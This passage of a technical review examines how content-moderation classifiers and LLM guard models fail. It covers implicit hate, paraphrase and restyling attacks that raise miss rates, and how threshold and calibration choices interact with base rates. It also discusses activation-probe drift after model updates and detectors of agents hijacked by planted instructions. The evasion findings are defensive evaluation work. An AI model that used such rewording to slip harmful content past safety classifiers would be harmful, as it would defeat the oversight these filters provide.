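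The main results include no harmless arguments, so they can't show whether a system that flags more is better at recognizing hostility or just more likely to flag any text. Qwen3Guard flagged 28% of the arguments that named the group and 71% of those that referred to it indirectly. Su and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to coded references, but odd phrasing could also explain the difference. Testing harmless texts in the same style would help determine which explanation is right.

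They also tried adding the unstated premise to the text. On the vaguest version, this raised the share flagged by one general-purpose judge, Qwen3-4B, from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models fail because they can't reconstruct the reasoning, not because they can't recognise hate. That may be right, but the premise openly claims that the group does harm, so a model that reacts only to open hostility would improve too.

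### Harmless changes to a chatbot's reply

With a chatbot's reply, it is often easier to tell whether rewording has removed the harm, because a recipe for poison is as dangerous in a list as in a paragraph. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies, half harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in three ordinary styles. People who labeled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table compares the original replies with those rewritten in the style that had the largest effect. All four classifiers are fine-tuned language models.

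| Classifier | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, restyled | Harmless replies flagged, original | Harmless replies flagged, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

There were 50 replies of each kind, so one reply is two percentage points. HarmBench's classifier missed 18 harmful replies instead of 6, which is hard to attribute to chance, while Llama Guard 3's changes are small enough to be noise. The three classifiers that missed more harmful replies also raised fewer false alarms, so the style seems to have made them more lenient overall. A lower threshold might catch some of the harmful replies they missed. Rewriting the replies as bulleted lists changed very little.

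Pinneri and Louizos measured how often paraphrasing a reply changes the label it gets from six guard models, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. They counted a reply as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases received the opposite label. Fewer than 1% of replies flipped when the model had confidently labeled the original safe, compared with between 36% and 75% when it had confidently labeled the original unsafe.

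The figures for unsafe replies are shaky. Values such as 50.00% and 75.00% suggest that few replies fell into this group. The measure also rises with the number of paraphrases, just as false alarms on a transcript rise with the number of segments. One small language model both wrote the paraphrases and judged which ones had kept the meaning. It did well on a standard test of sentence similarity, but that test doesn't measure whether a hateful remark is still hateful after rewording. If the model softened some remarks and approved the softened versions, the guard models were right to change their verdicts on them.

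Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by leaving 600 replies unchanged and adding text around them. Additions that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. For the other language models they tested, the figure was 0.6% or less.

Effects this small are easy to confuse with noise, so the researchers gave most of the judges the same input three times. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of replies, so its 2.1% effect is meaningful. DeepSeek's chat model gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8%, which would make a 2% effect impossible to detect. The effect on the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never exceeded that model's noise.

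### Whether the harm survives

People can also reword hate deliberately to get it past a classifier. In a second part of the HateBench study, Shen and colleagues found that automated rewording got most flagged hate past the classifiers they tested, which were Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Becker and colleagues found the same in their replication.

Becker and colleagues also found that biased sampling had inflated the original rates. The original study started from 120 texts that all three classifiers had flagged. For OpenAI's endpoint, however, it used a lower threshold to select texts than to decide whether a rewording had succeeded, so six of the 120 counted as successes before they were reworded. When Becker and colleagues drew a new random sample with matching thresholds, success rates were 6.2 percentage points lower on average. Some of that difference may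 be chance, since the new sample was just as small.

A larger doubt is whether the reworded texts were still hateful. Becker and colleagues read ten paraphrases aimed at Perspective and found that five no longer attacked the same group and four were no longer hateful. Some texts may have had both faults, so between one and five of the ten kept the original attack. Perspective should pass a text that is no longer hateful, but it should still flag one that attacks a different group. Other kinds of rewording preserved the meaning better. In similarly small checks, 70% to 100% of the reworded texts were as hateful as the originals.

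The figure that matters is a product:

harmful texts that get through = share that gets past the classifier × share of those still harmful

The least successful kind of rewording got 66.7% of the fair sample past the newer version of OpenAI's endpoint, and about 80% of the texts that got through were still as hateful as before. This means about 53% of the sample got through without becoming less hateful, which is a serious failure. If only 30% of the texts that got through had stayed as hateful, that figure would have been 20%.

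An evasion rate therefore means little until someone has checked that the reworded texts are still harmful, and ten texts are too few for that check. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The same problem affects comparisons between classifiers. The newer endpoint's overall evasion rate was about five percentage points lower than the old one's, but one kind of rewording evaded the newer endpoint slightly more often. That kind often changed the words naming the group, so Becker and colleagues think the endpoint may have been right to pass some of the reworded texts.

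### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to train on more implicit examples. After Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT on ToxiGen, its AUC on ToxiGen's human-checked statements rose from 0.57 to 0.96. The gains were much smaller on three datasets that GPT-3 didn't generate. On Latent Hatred, for instance, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.67, so the classifier would still rank a random harmless tweet above a random hateful one about a third of the time. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes Latent Hatred as 22,056 tweets from US extremist groups' accounts, including 6,346 implicitly hateful ones, each paired with a statement of what it implies.

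Another approach is to supply the background a post leaves out, but doing so for every post is slow. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) sorts posts by how much context they need and processes each kind differently. It reports better detection than earlier methods on four datasets and much shorter running times than methods based on large language models.

Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models for consistency directly. For each set of n paraphrases, they chose a target score p̂ and penalised the model for every score pᵢ that differed from it:

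L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This method needs no human labels, but it can make a model consistent without making it accurate. When the target was the average score of the set, the models drifted towards rating everything as safe, and their accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human labels, fell by about one percentage point. The researchers therefore based the target on how the scores were spread. For example, they set it near the lower scores when a few paraphrases scored as much safer than the rest.

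With this target, the average flip rate fell by 58%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about 1.6 percentage points on average, although the smaller Granite Guardian's accuracy fell slightly. ShieldGemma's flip rate roughly halved, but its accuracy was still no better than chance, rising only from 48% to 49%.

Results were mixed for writing styles absent from the training. Among replies that each model had classified as safe with high confidence, the flip rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian. Most chatbot replies are harmless, so these extra flips could outweigh the improvement on unsafe replies.

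For a general-purpose judge, changing the instructions may be enough. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, tone reversed at most 0.6% of its correct verdicts, down from 2.1%. But on refusals alone, the rate rose from 0.4% to 2.3%.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts of a classifier that make it vulnerable. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw's comments and on ToxiGen, then made small automated changes to test texts and kept only the versions that made a classifier mislabel a text it had labeled correctly. Because of this selection, a classifier's accuracy on the kept texts is close to zero. Between 33% and 69% of the attempts to cause such an error succeeded, depending on the classifier.

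BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, components that combine information from different words. The researchers switched off one head at a time to see which contributed to the errors, then tested each classifier with the two worst heads off. They compared this with adversarial training, which adds small disturbances to the model's numerical representation of words during training, and with data augmentation, which here means adding altered texts to the training data. Each cell gives accuracy on altered texts, then on ordinary ones.

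| Repair | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 94.9% | 0% / 94.5% | 0.2% / 82.3% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Two heads off | 66.0% / 94.7% | 73.1% / 93.9% | 29.1% / 81.4% | 29.8% / 85.5% |
| Adversarial training | 42.7% / 95.0% | 69.0% / 94.9% | 35.0% / 83.2% | 38.7% / 86.9% |
| Data augmentation | 65.8% / 88.7% | 59.1% / 83.6% | 45.3% / 82.9% | 58.9% / 86.5% |

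Switching off heads worked best on Jigsaw's comments, and data augmentation worked best on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain that the Jigsaw classifiers depend heavily on a single head, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on more of them. Adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw. BERT's 42.7% came from its best round, and the figure fell to 10.9% one round later.

The Jigsaw results are less impressive than they look, because only 583 of the 7,400 test comments were toxic. The changes reversed BERT's verdict on 5,026 comments, so at least 88% of these were harmless comments that BERT now flagged. A classifier that never flagged anything would have beaten all three repairs. The attention head that mattered most also helps the classifiers recognise toxicity. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, switching it off in RoBERTa cut accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%.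 The repair reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary comments, mainly because so few of them are toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried the method on a guard model, Llama Guard 2. Switching off one of its 1,024 heads raised accuracy on altered ToxiGen statements by 37.3 percentage points, but they have not yet measured how many ordinary statements the model then gets wrong.

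## What a score means on a new kind of text

Sometimes a classifier's scores are still useful on a new kind of text and only the threshold is wrong. If the classifier still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones but gives all texts lower scores than before, the developer only has to lower the threshold. If it no longer ranks them that way, no threshold will help, and the developer needs new training data or a different classifier. Precision and recall at a single threshold can be equally bad in both cases.

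### Ranking and thresholds

Perspective failed on ToxicChat partly because of the threshold. At 0.7, the threshold that Jigsaw recommended, it caught 2.7% of the toxic requests. But Lin and colleagues used a much lower cut-off, about 0.04, to decide which requests to read, and only one of the 48 toxic requests in their trial data scored below it.

In their first main batch, 2,931 of 7,599 requests scored above the 0.04 threshold. If about 7% of the batch was toxic, as in the trial, this threshold would have a recall of about 98%, a false positive rate of about 34% and a precision of about 18%. The recall estimate may be slightly too high, because Lin and colleagues used the same trial data to choose the threshold and estimate its recall. The threshold saved 61% of the work of reading requests, but a filter that used it would block about a third of harmless requests, too many to be useful.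 Lin and colleagues concluded that no threshold separated toxic requests cleanly from the rest, although higher scores generally meant a higher chance of toxicity.

In other cases even the ranking is unreliable. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise runs in which a planted instruction had taken control of an agent. The classifiers were trained on synthetic runs from one benchmark, AgentDrift, and had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52 on recorded runs from another, AgentDojo, where guessing gives 0.5. One of them reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo instead, so the AgentDojo runs weren't hard to classify. When trained on AgentDrift, it had probably learned surface features, such as fixed attack phrases, that differ between the two benchmarks. A general-purpose judge with published instructions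 and no training on either benchmark reached 0.930.

Perspective also makes errors that no threshold can fix. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human labels for incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. They also cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while it scored the same insult in English at 0.97. A website with readers in both languages couldn't use one threshold for both.

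A developer can try to avoid the problem by setting the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, but that rate may not carry over to new text either. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity rather than in the prompt's wording. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, one detector then flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Using only 200 Dolly prompts to set the threshold would normally cause an error of just one or two percentage points, which is too small to explain the increase. This detector evidently scores real users' prompts as more suspicious than curated ones.

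When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on real prompts instead, false alarms fell, but the detectors missed many jailbreaks of certain kinds, including some kinds for which AUC was high. AUC averages performance over every false positive rate, including rates too high for any developer to accept, so it can be high even when a detector catches few jailbreaks at a strict threshold.

Thresholds can also send too many texts for review. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that classifies a text only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the text to a human reviewer or a stronger model. On development data, the threshold let the model classify at least 80% of cases. Without special calibration training, that share fell to between 34% and 42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks, two of which covered agents' behaviour and written policies. F1 stayed high on the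 cases the model did classify, so the main effect was that many more cases went to review.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Becker and colleagues, in their replication of HateBench, plotted each classifier's F1 at every threshold. The curves had three shapes:

| Shape of the curve | Classifiers | Effect of a poorly chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Long plateau | Both versions of Detoxify, LFTW, TweetHate | Small |
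| Bell | Perspective, OpenAI's omni-moderation | Moderate, as F1 falls away on both sides of the peak |
| Narrow, irregular peak | HSBERT, BERT-HateXplain | Large |

A plateau means few texts have scores in the middle of the range, so moving the threshold changes few decisions. Perspective and omni-moderation give more texts mid-range scores. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain give most texts low scores, and their best thresholds are also low.

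Becker and colleagues then scored each classifier at the peak of its own curve. If t* is the threshold with the highest F1 on the test data,

F1(t*) ≥ F1(t) for every other threshold t

so the result is at least as good as anything a developer could have achieved by choosing the threshold beforehand. With 7,838 samples, luck accounts for little of the advantage. The larger problem is that the peak depends on this particular mix of texts, and a developer with unlabelled traffic can't locate it. The advantage is smallest for classifiers with a plateau and largest for those with a narrow peak, so the method also distorts comparisons between them.

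Scoring each classifier at its best threshold also sets a minimum F1. The available thresholds include zero, which flags every sample. Since 46% of the original samples are hateful, that threshold gives an F1 of 0.63, and no classifier can score lower. BERT-HateXplain's 0.72 is therefore only 0.09 above the minimum.

The curves also make it doubtful that a better threshold explains why Detoxify (Unbiased) scored higher in the replication than in the original study. Its curve is a plateau, and Becker and colleagues report large changes in threshold only for two other classifiers. Something else may have changed, such as the model version or the type of score used.

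### When harmful texts are rare

As with the attacks on Wikipedia, precision falls when harmful texts are rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. If π is the base rate, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

In Shen and colleagues' original results, Perspective had a recall of 0.87 and a false positive rate of about 0.22. If it screened 100,000 texts, 1,000 of them harmful, with the same error rates, it would flag about 870 harmful texts and 21,800 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 4%. The table gives precision at other base rates for Perspective and for TweetHate, the best classifier in that study.

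| Share of texts that are harmful | Perspective | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (HateBench) | 77% | 89% |
| 10% | 30% | 51% |
| 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Perspective's false positive rate would have to be about 0.9%, or 1/25 of its actual rate, for half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1% with the same recall.

The formula works well on real data when its inputs are right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), whose example comes from outside content moderation, applied one detector to three pools of data. In two pools, 100% and 82% of the items were genuine cases, and the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% were genuine, and precision was 18.3%, close to the formula's 17.7%. Precision can mean little by itself, since any detector would score 100% on the pool that contained only genuine cases.

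It is harder to know whether the false positive rate will stay the same. Many of HateBench's harmless samples contain swearing because the jailbreak prompts required it, so 22% is probably far too high for ordinary chatbot replies, and the 4% is more an illustration than a forecast. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much the choice of harmless texts affects precision. One of their classifiers had an AUC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. When 2% of all runs were hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one. When they changed only the share of harmless runs that resemble attacks, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

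Published tests of such detectors rarely come near these conditions. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations, which they found through targeted searches that may have missed others. In the evaluations that included both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the 11 varied that share. The general-purpose judge that had ranked AgentDojo's runs so well also had low precision. When it used an open model, its precision was 9.6% at a 2% attack rate.

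### Calibration

A classifier's score would be easier to use if it equaled the chance that a text is harmful. Calibration is how closely the two match. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are harmful.

Perspective's scores don't have this meaning on most streams of text. Hartmann and colleagues report that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the scores are normalised to a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 really did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset. The odds would be 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. For a stream with base rate π, and otherwise similar texts, they become

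odds = 2.33 × π / (1 − π)

At a base rate of 1%, this gives a probability of about 2%. A text would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being toxic.

On ToxicChat, however, the error went the other way. With 7% of requests toxic, the formula gives a probability of about 15% for a request that scores 0.7, yet about ten of the eleven requests above that threshold were toxic. Eleven requests is a small sample, but both this result and the recall of 2.7% are consistent with toxic requests getting much lower scores than toxic comments do. Correcting for the base rate helps only if harmful and harmless texts each still get their usual scores.

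A score may also reflect only part of the text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, an undocumented limit. A 200-word chatbot reply has roughly 1,200 characters, so most of it would have had no effect on the score.

Guard models usually answer "safe" or "unsafe", but a developer with access to the model can read off the probability it gave to each word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, did this for nine guard models. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen answer, and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

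ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 texts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and labels the other 200 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 12%.

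The table shows four of the models. Each cell gives the average ECE, with the lowest and highest ECE on any single test set in brackets.

| Guard model | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0–68.1) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6–33.4) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3) |
| WildGuard | 14.4% (4.4–33.8) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% (7.7–17.7) |

WildGuard had the lowest average on requests and MD-Judge the lowest on replies. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to overconfidence. On one set of requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence.

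For a model that is almost always nearly certain, though, ECE is close to the error rate, so it adds little information beyond accuracy. The errors also include cases where the guard model's policy differs from the one used to label the data. WildGuard's 33.8% comes from OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has its own categories. A high ECE there could mean that WildGuard is overconfident, or that it is applying a different policy with high confidence.

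One of the paper's main examples is hard to explain by overconfidence alone. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an ECE of 34.9%. If that F1 is for the harmful class, at least 87% of its answers were right, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. The other 22 points would have to come from answers that were right more often than their confidence implied, or from a mistake in the calculation.

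ECE also varied with the model that wrote the reply. For Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Some of these subsets are probably small, since two classifiers had a perfect F1 on Qwen's replies. But Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that guard models learn patterns specific to the models that produced their training data. If so, a threshold set for one chatbot may not suit another.

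A classifier's score for a reply can largely reflect the request. Liu and colleagues paired 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests with a reply of a single space. This reply is harmless, but Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 63% after safe requests and 16% after unsafe ones. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in a few words may therefore get a bad score.

The usual fix for miscalibrated probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards 50%. This leaves the safe-or-unsafe answers unchanged, so it can't correct wrong ones. Liu and colleagues chose the constant on one small dataset and applied it to the other datasets. Scaling lowered Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on replies from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's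 from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It measures how strongly the model favours each label when the input is blank, then corrects for that bias. It helped most of the models on requests, but WildGuard's ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, and MD-Judge's ECE on replies rose to 33.3%. A developer without labelled examples could not tell whether the method had made calibration better or worse.

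Newer guard models still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested but had less reliable confidence scores. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75%.

### When the model underneath changes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the language model it monitors, rather than text. It needs little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway. But if the developer replaces the language model and keeps the probe, the probe receives activations unlike those it was trained on. Detoxify and Llama Guard don't have this problem because they compute their own representations of the text, so a new chatbot changes only the text they receive.

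Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then swapped in an updated language model and changed nothing else, making 18 such comparisons with 16 updates. The first numerical column below shows the average ratio over many random splits of the data.

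| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, base versions | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, chat versions | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5, chat versions | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
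| Mistral 7B 0.1 to 0.2, chat versions | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the last row, the probe lost half its detections. Yet AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, including these two.

A shift in the scores explains most of this. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and the probe flags about 9% of harmless prompts. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking is unchanged. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the scores predicted the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the cases they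 had registered in advance.

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. Eight of those ten increases came from the first part of the study, where most of the updates turned a base model into a chat model, a bigger change than a routine release. In the second part, which covered chat-model releases and separate stages of training, the rate at least doubled in only two of nine comparisons. The two parts also formatted the prompts differently, so the kind of update may not explain the difference between them.

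To correct the threshold, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This needed no new labels. In the nine comparisons of the first part, it brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target, but it did not always restore detection. For the Mistral model in the first row, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after this correction, compared with 39.6% before the update.

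A developer who monitored only AUC would not have known that a repair was needed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), a study of 2,520 combinations of models, probes and updates, used AUC to judge whether a probe had gone stale. By its criteria, none of the probes in Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons had gone stale. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also relied on AUC to conclude that probes remain reusable. According to Shire and Kim, that paper's transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

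In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of Civil Comments, then disturbed the embeddings to imitate an update to the embedding model. AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer who watched only average confidence might have noticed little. ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the largest disturbance, and 72% of all mistakes had a confidence above 0.8.

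Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance that caused this as about 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of one degree. But in the main version of the experiment, their formula adds random noise of size 0.02 to each of at least 896 dimensions. The noise then has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns the embedding by roughly 30 degrees. They report a similar collapse with two other kinds of disturbance, and they caution that real updates may behave differently. Shire and Kim's real updates did behave differently, because the ranking held up and only the threshold no longer worked.

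### Scores as a yardstick over time

A provider can also update the classifier itself. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without telling users, and researchers kept comparing new scores with old ones.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts. Its creators used Perspective to select about 100,000 sentences from the web, with 25,000 in each quarter of the scoring range. They split each sentence in two so that researchers could prompt a language model with the first half and score the continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective in February 2023.

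| | Original scores, 2020 | New scores, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5, counted as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences at 0.75 or higher | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% drop in toxic prompts, although the counts in its table give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The newer version of the classifier may well have been more accurate, with fewer false alarms on words like "gay", but without human labels the rescoring can't show whether it was. Either way, the text of the prompts hadn't changed, so a model that wrote exactly the same text in both years would have seemed to improve.

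Researchers often made this worse by keeping the published labels for the prompts and scoring only the continuations with the new version of the classifier. Many prompts in the "toxic" group scored as harmless under the new version, and these tended to draw milder continuations. As a result, language models looked less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both the prompts and the continuations.

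The change also affected HELM, a public benchmark comparing 37 language models. Its maintainers added models over several months and kept each one's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, the share of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

That jump came from a drop of under two percentage points, from 10.7% of continuations to 9.0%. Models in the lower half of the table were so close together that a change this small could move one 12 places. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so HELM's ranking could still separate the best models from the worst, but much of the order in between depended on when the text was scored.

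Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old and new text with the same version of it. Hartmann and colleagues see a similar risk in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, because the name omni-moderation-latest can point to a different model at any time. Dated versions are at least a partial safeguard, and Becker and colleagues were able to request one from September 2024.

### One tool as filter and judge

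When developers use one classifier both to clean a model's training data and to grade the finished model, the grade can hide the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 2% of the training text is hostile, half of it openly and half in veiled terms. The classifier catches 90% of the open hostility and 10% of the veiled kind. The figures in the table are invented, on the assumption that the model writes each kind of text as often as it appeared in training.

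| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Open hostility | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Veiled hostility | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| True total | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Total that the classifier detects | 1.0% | 0.18% |

Real hostility has halved, but measured hostility has fallen by 82%, because most of what remains is the kind the classifier misses. False alarms can also exaggerate the improvement. If the filter removes harmless text in dialect, the finished model may write less of it, and measured hostility then falls because the classifier has less dialect to flag wrongly.

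Hartmann and colleagues argue that this happened across a whole field. Of the 241 papers in their survey, 18 were critiques of Perspective. They sorted the other 223 by how researchers had used it:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline for comparison with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring behaviour in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

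They describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for new classifiers and for methods of making language models less toxic. Other researchers then tested these systems on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled, or with Perspective directly. A system that had learned Perspective's errors would do well on such a test. Using human labels doesn't always solve the problem. When Perspective's scores match a benchmark whose labels follow Jigsaw's own instructions to annotators, the match shows only that Perspective learned those instructions.

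The survey doesn't show how often the full loop occurred, with developers using Perspective both to filter and to grade the same model. Its categories add up to 223, so each paper was apparently counted under only one main use. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about the loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search, and that nobody has yet used their archive to measure the effect of changing versions or thresholds. They also warn that their account may underrate the cases where Perspective worked well. Perspective's faults were unusually easy to find because Jigsaw published training data, technical papers and its own tests for bias, so the amount of criticism isn't evidence that it was worse than systems that outsiders can't inspect.

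## Retraining, replacing and testing the classifier

When a classifier can't be fixed by adjusting its threshold, the main remedies are to change the cues it relies on, change its definition of harm, or replace it.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on text from the place of use | The cues, and usually the definition of harm too | Labelled text of that kind |
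| Invariant learning | The cues | Labelled text from several other sources |
| A policy in the prompt | The definition of harm | A written policy and a model that can apply it |
| A general-purpose judge | The whole classifier | Instructions and more computing power |

### Training on text from the place of use

The strongest evidence for retraining is the ToxicChat experiment, in which one encoder scored 28.4 after training on comments and 72.1 after training on chat requests. Retraining doesn't always take much data. Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese guard model reached an F1 of 0.965 after training on 16,267 texts and 0.956 after training on only 1,078, though the version trained on fewer texts flagged 1.7% of harmless texts, compared with 0.2% for the full version. Both F1 scores are inflated because the training and test texts came from the same pool. But the full version also improved from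 0.538 to 0.645 on ToxicChat's mostly English requests, so adapting the model to Taiwan doesn't seem to have harmed its performance elsewhere.

The smaller version's extra false alarms may come partly from its training mix, since half of its training texts were harmful, compared with 7% for the full version. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a similar effect, in which doubling the share of safe examples made a model pass some borderline texts it had previously flagged. Changing the training mix therefore acts somewhat like moving the threshold for flagging a text, and a developer who balances the two classes for convenience may end up with a model that is too strict for ordinary traffic.

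Current guard models already train on chatbot requests and replies, but people wrote little of this text. Language models produced 75,380 of the 86,759 training examples in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), annotators wrote 9,491, and 1,888 came from real chatbot users. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) translated WildGuard's data into 16 more languages and added real conversations. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) used a pool of language models to write every reply in its English training set. The table adds Wu and colleagues' figures on the size and sources of several guard models' training data.

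| Guard model | Training examples | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 13,997 | A public set of conversations between crowd workers and a chatbot, plus Meta's own data |
| WildGuard | 86,759 | 87% machine-written, 11% written by annotators, 2% from real users |
| NemoGuard (third version) | 514,617 | Entirely synthetic, according to Chu and colleagues |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (English) | 584,575 | Entirely machine-written |
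| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | Human and synthetic, in unstated proportions |
| PolyGuard | 1.91 million | 77% machine translations of WildGuard's data, 23% real conversations |

Models also supplied most of the labels, so a new guard model can inherit mistakes from older models. GPT-4 labelled WildGuard's synthetic replies, and people who checked 500 items agreed with 92% of its labels for harmful requests but only 82% of its labels for harmful replies. OpenAI's moderation endpoint labelled the examples from real users. It caught only 11.7% of the toxic requests in ToxicChat, so some of the real requests labelled harmless in WildGuard may well be harmful. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models voted on each label.

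Machine-written training text also has weaknesses. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that synthetic prompts tend to be too clean and explicit, so a classifier may learn the generator's habits instead of the safety policy. *BARRED* (2026), which describes how to produce training data for custom policies, adds that generated texts tend to cluster around typical cases. Developers try to add variety by starting from real prompts or by using many models to generate the text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 models for its agent guard.

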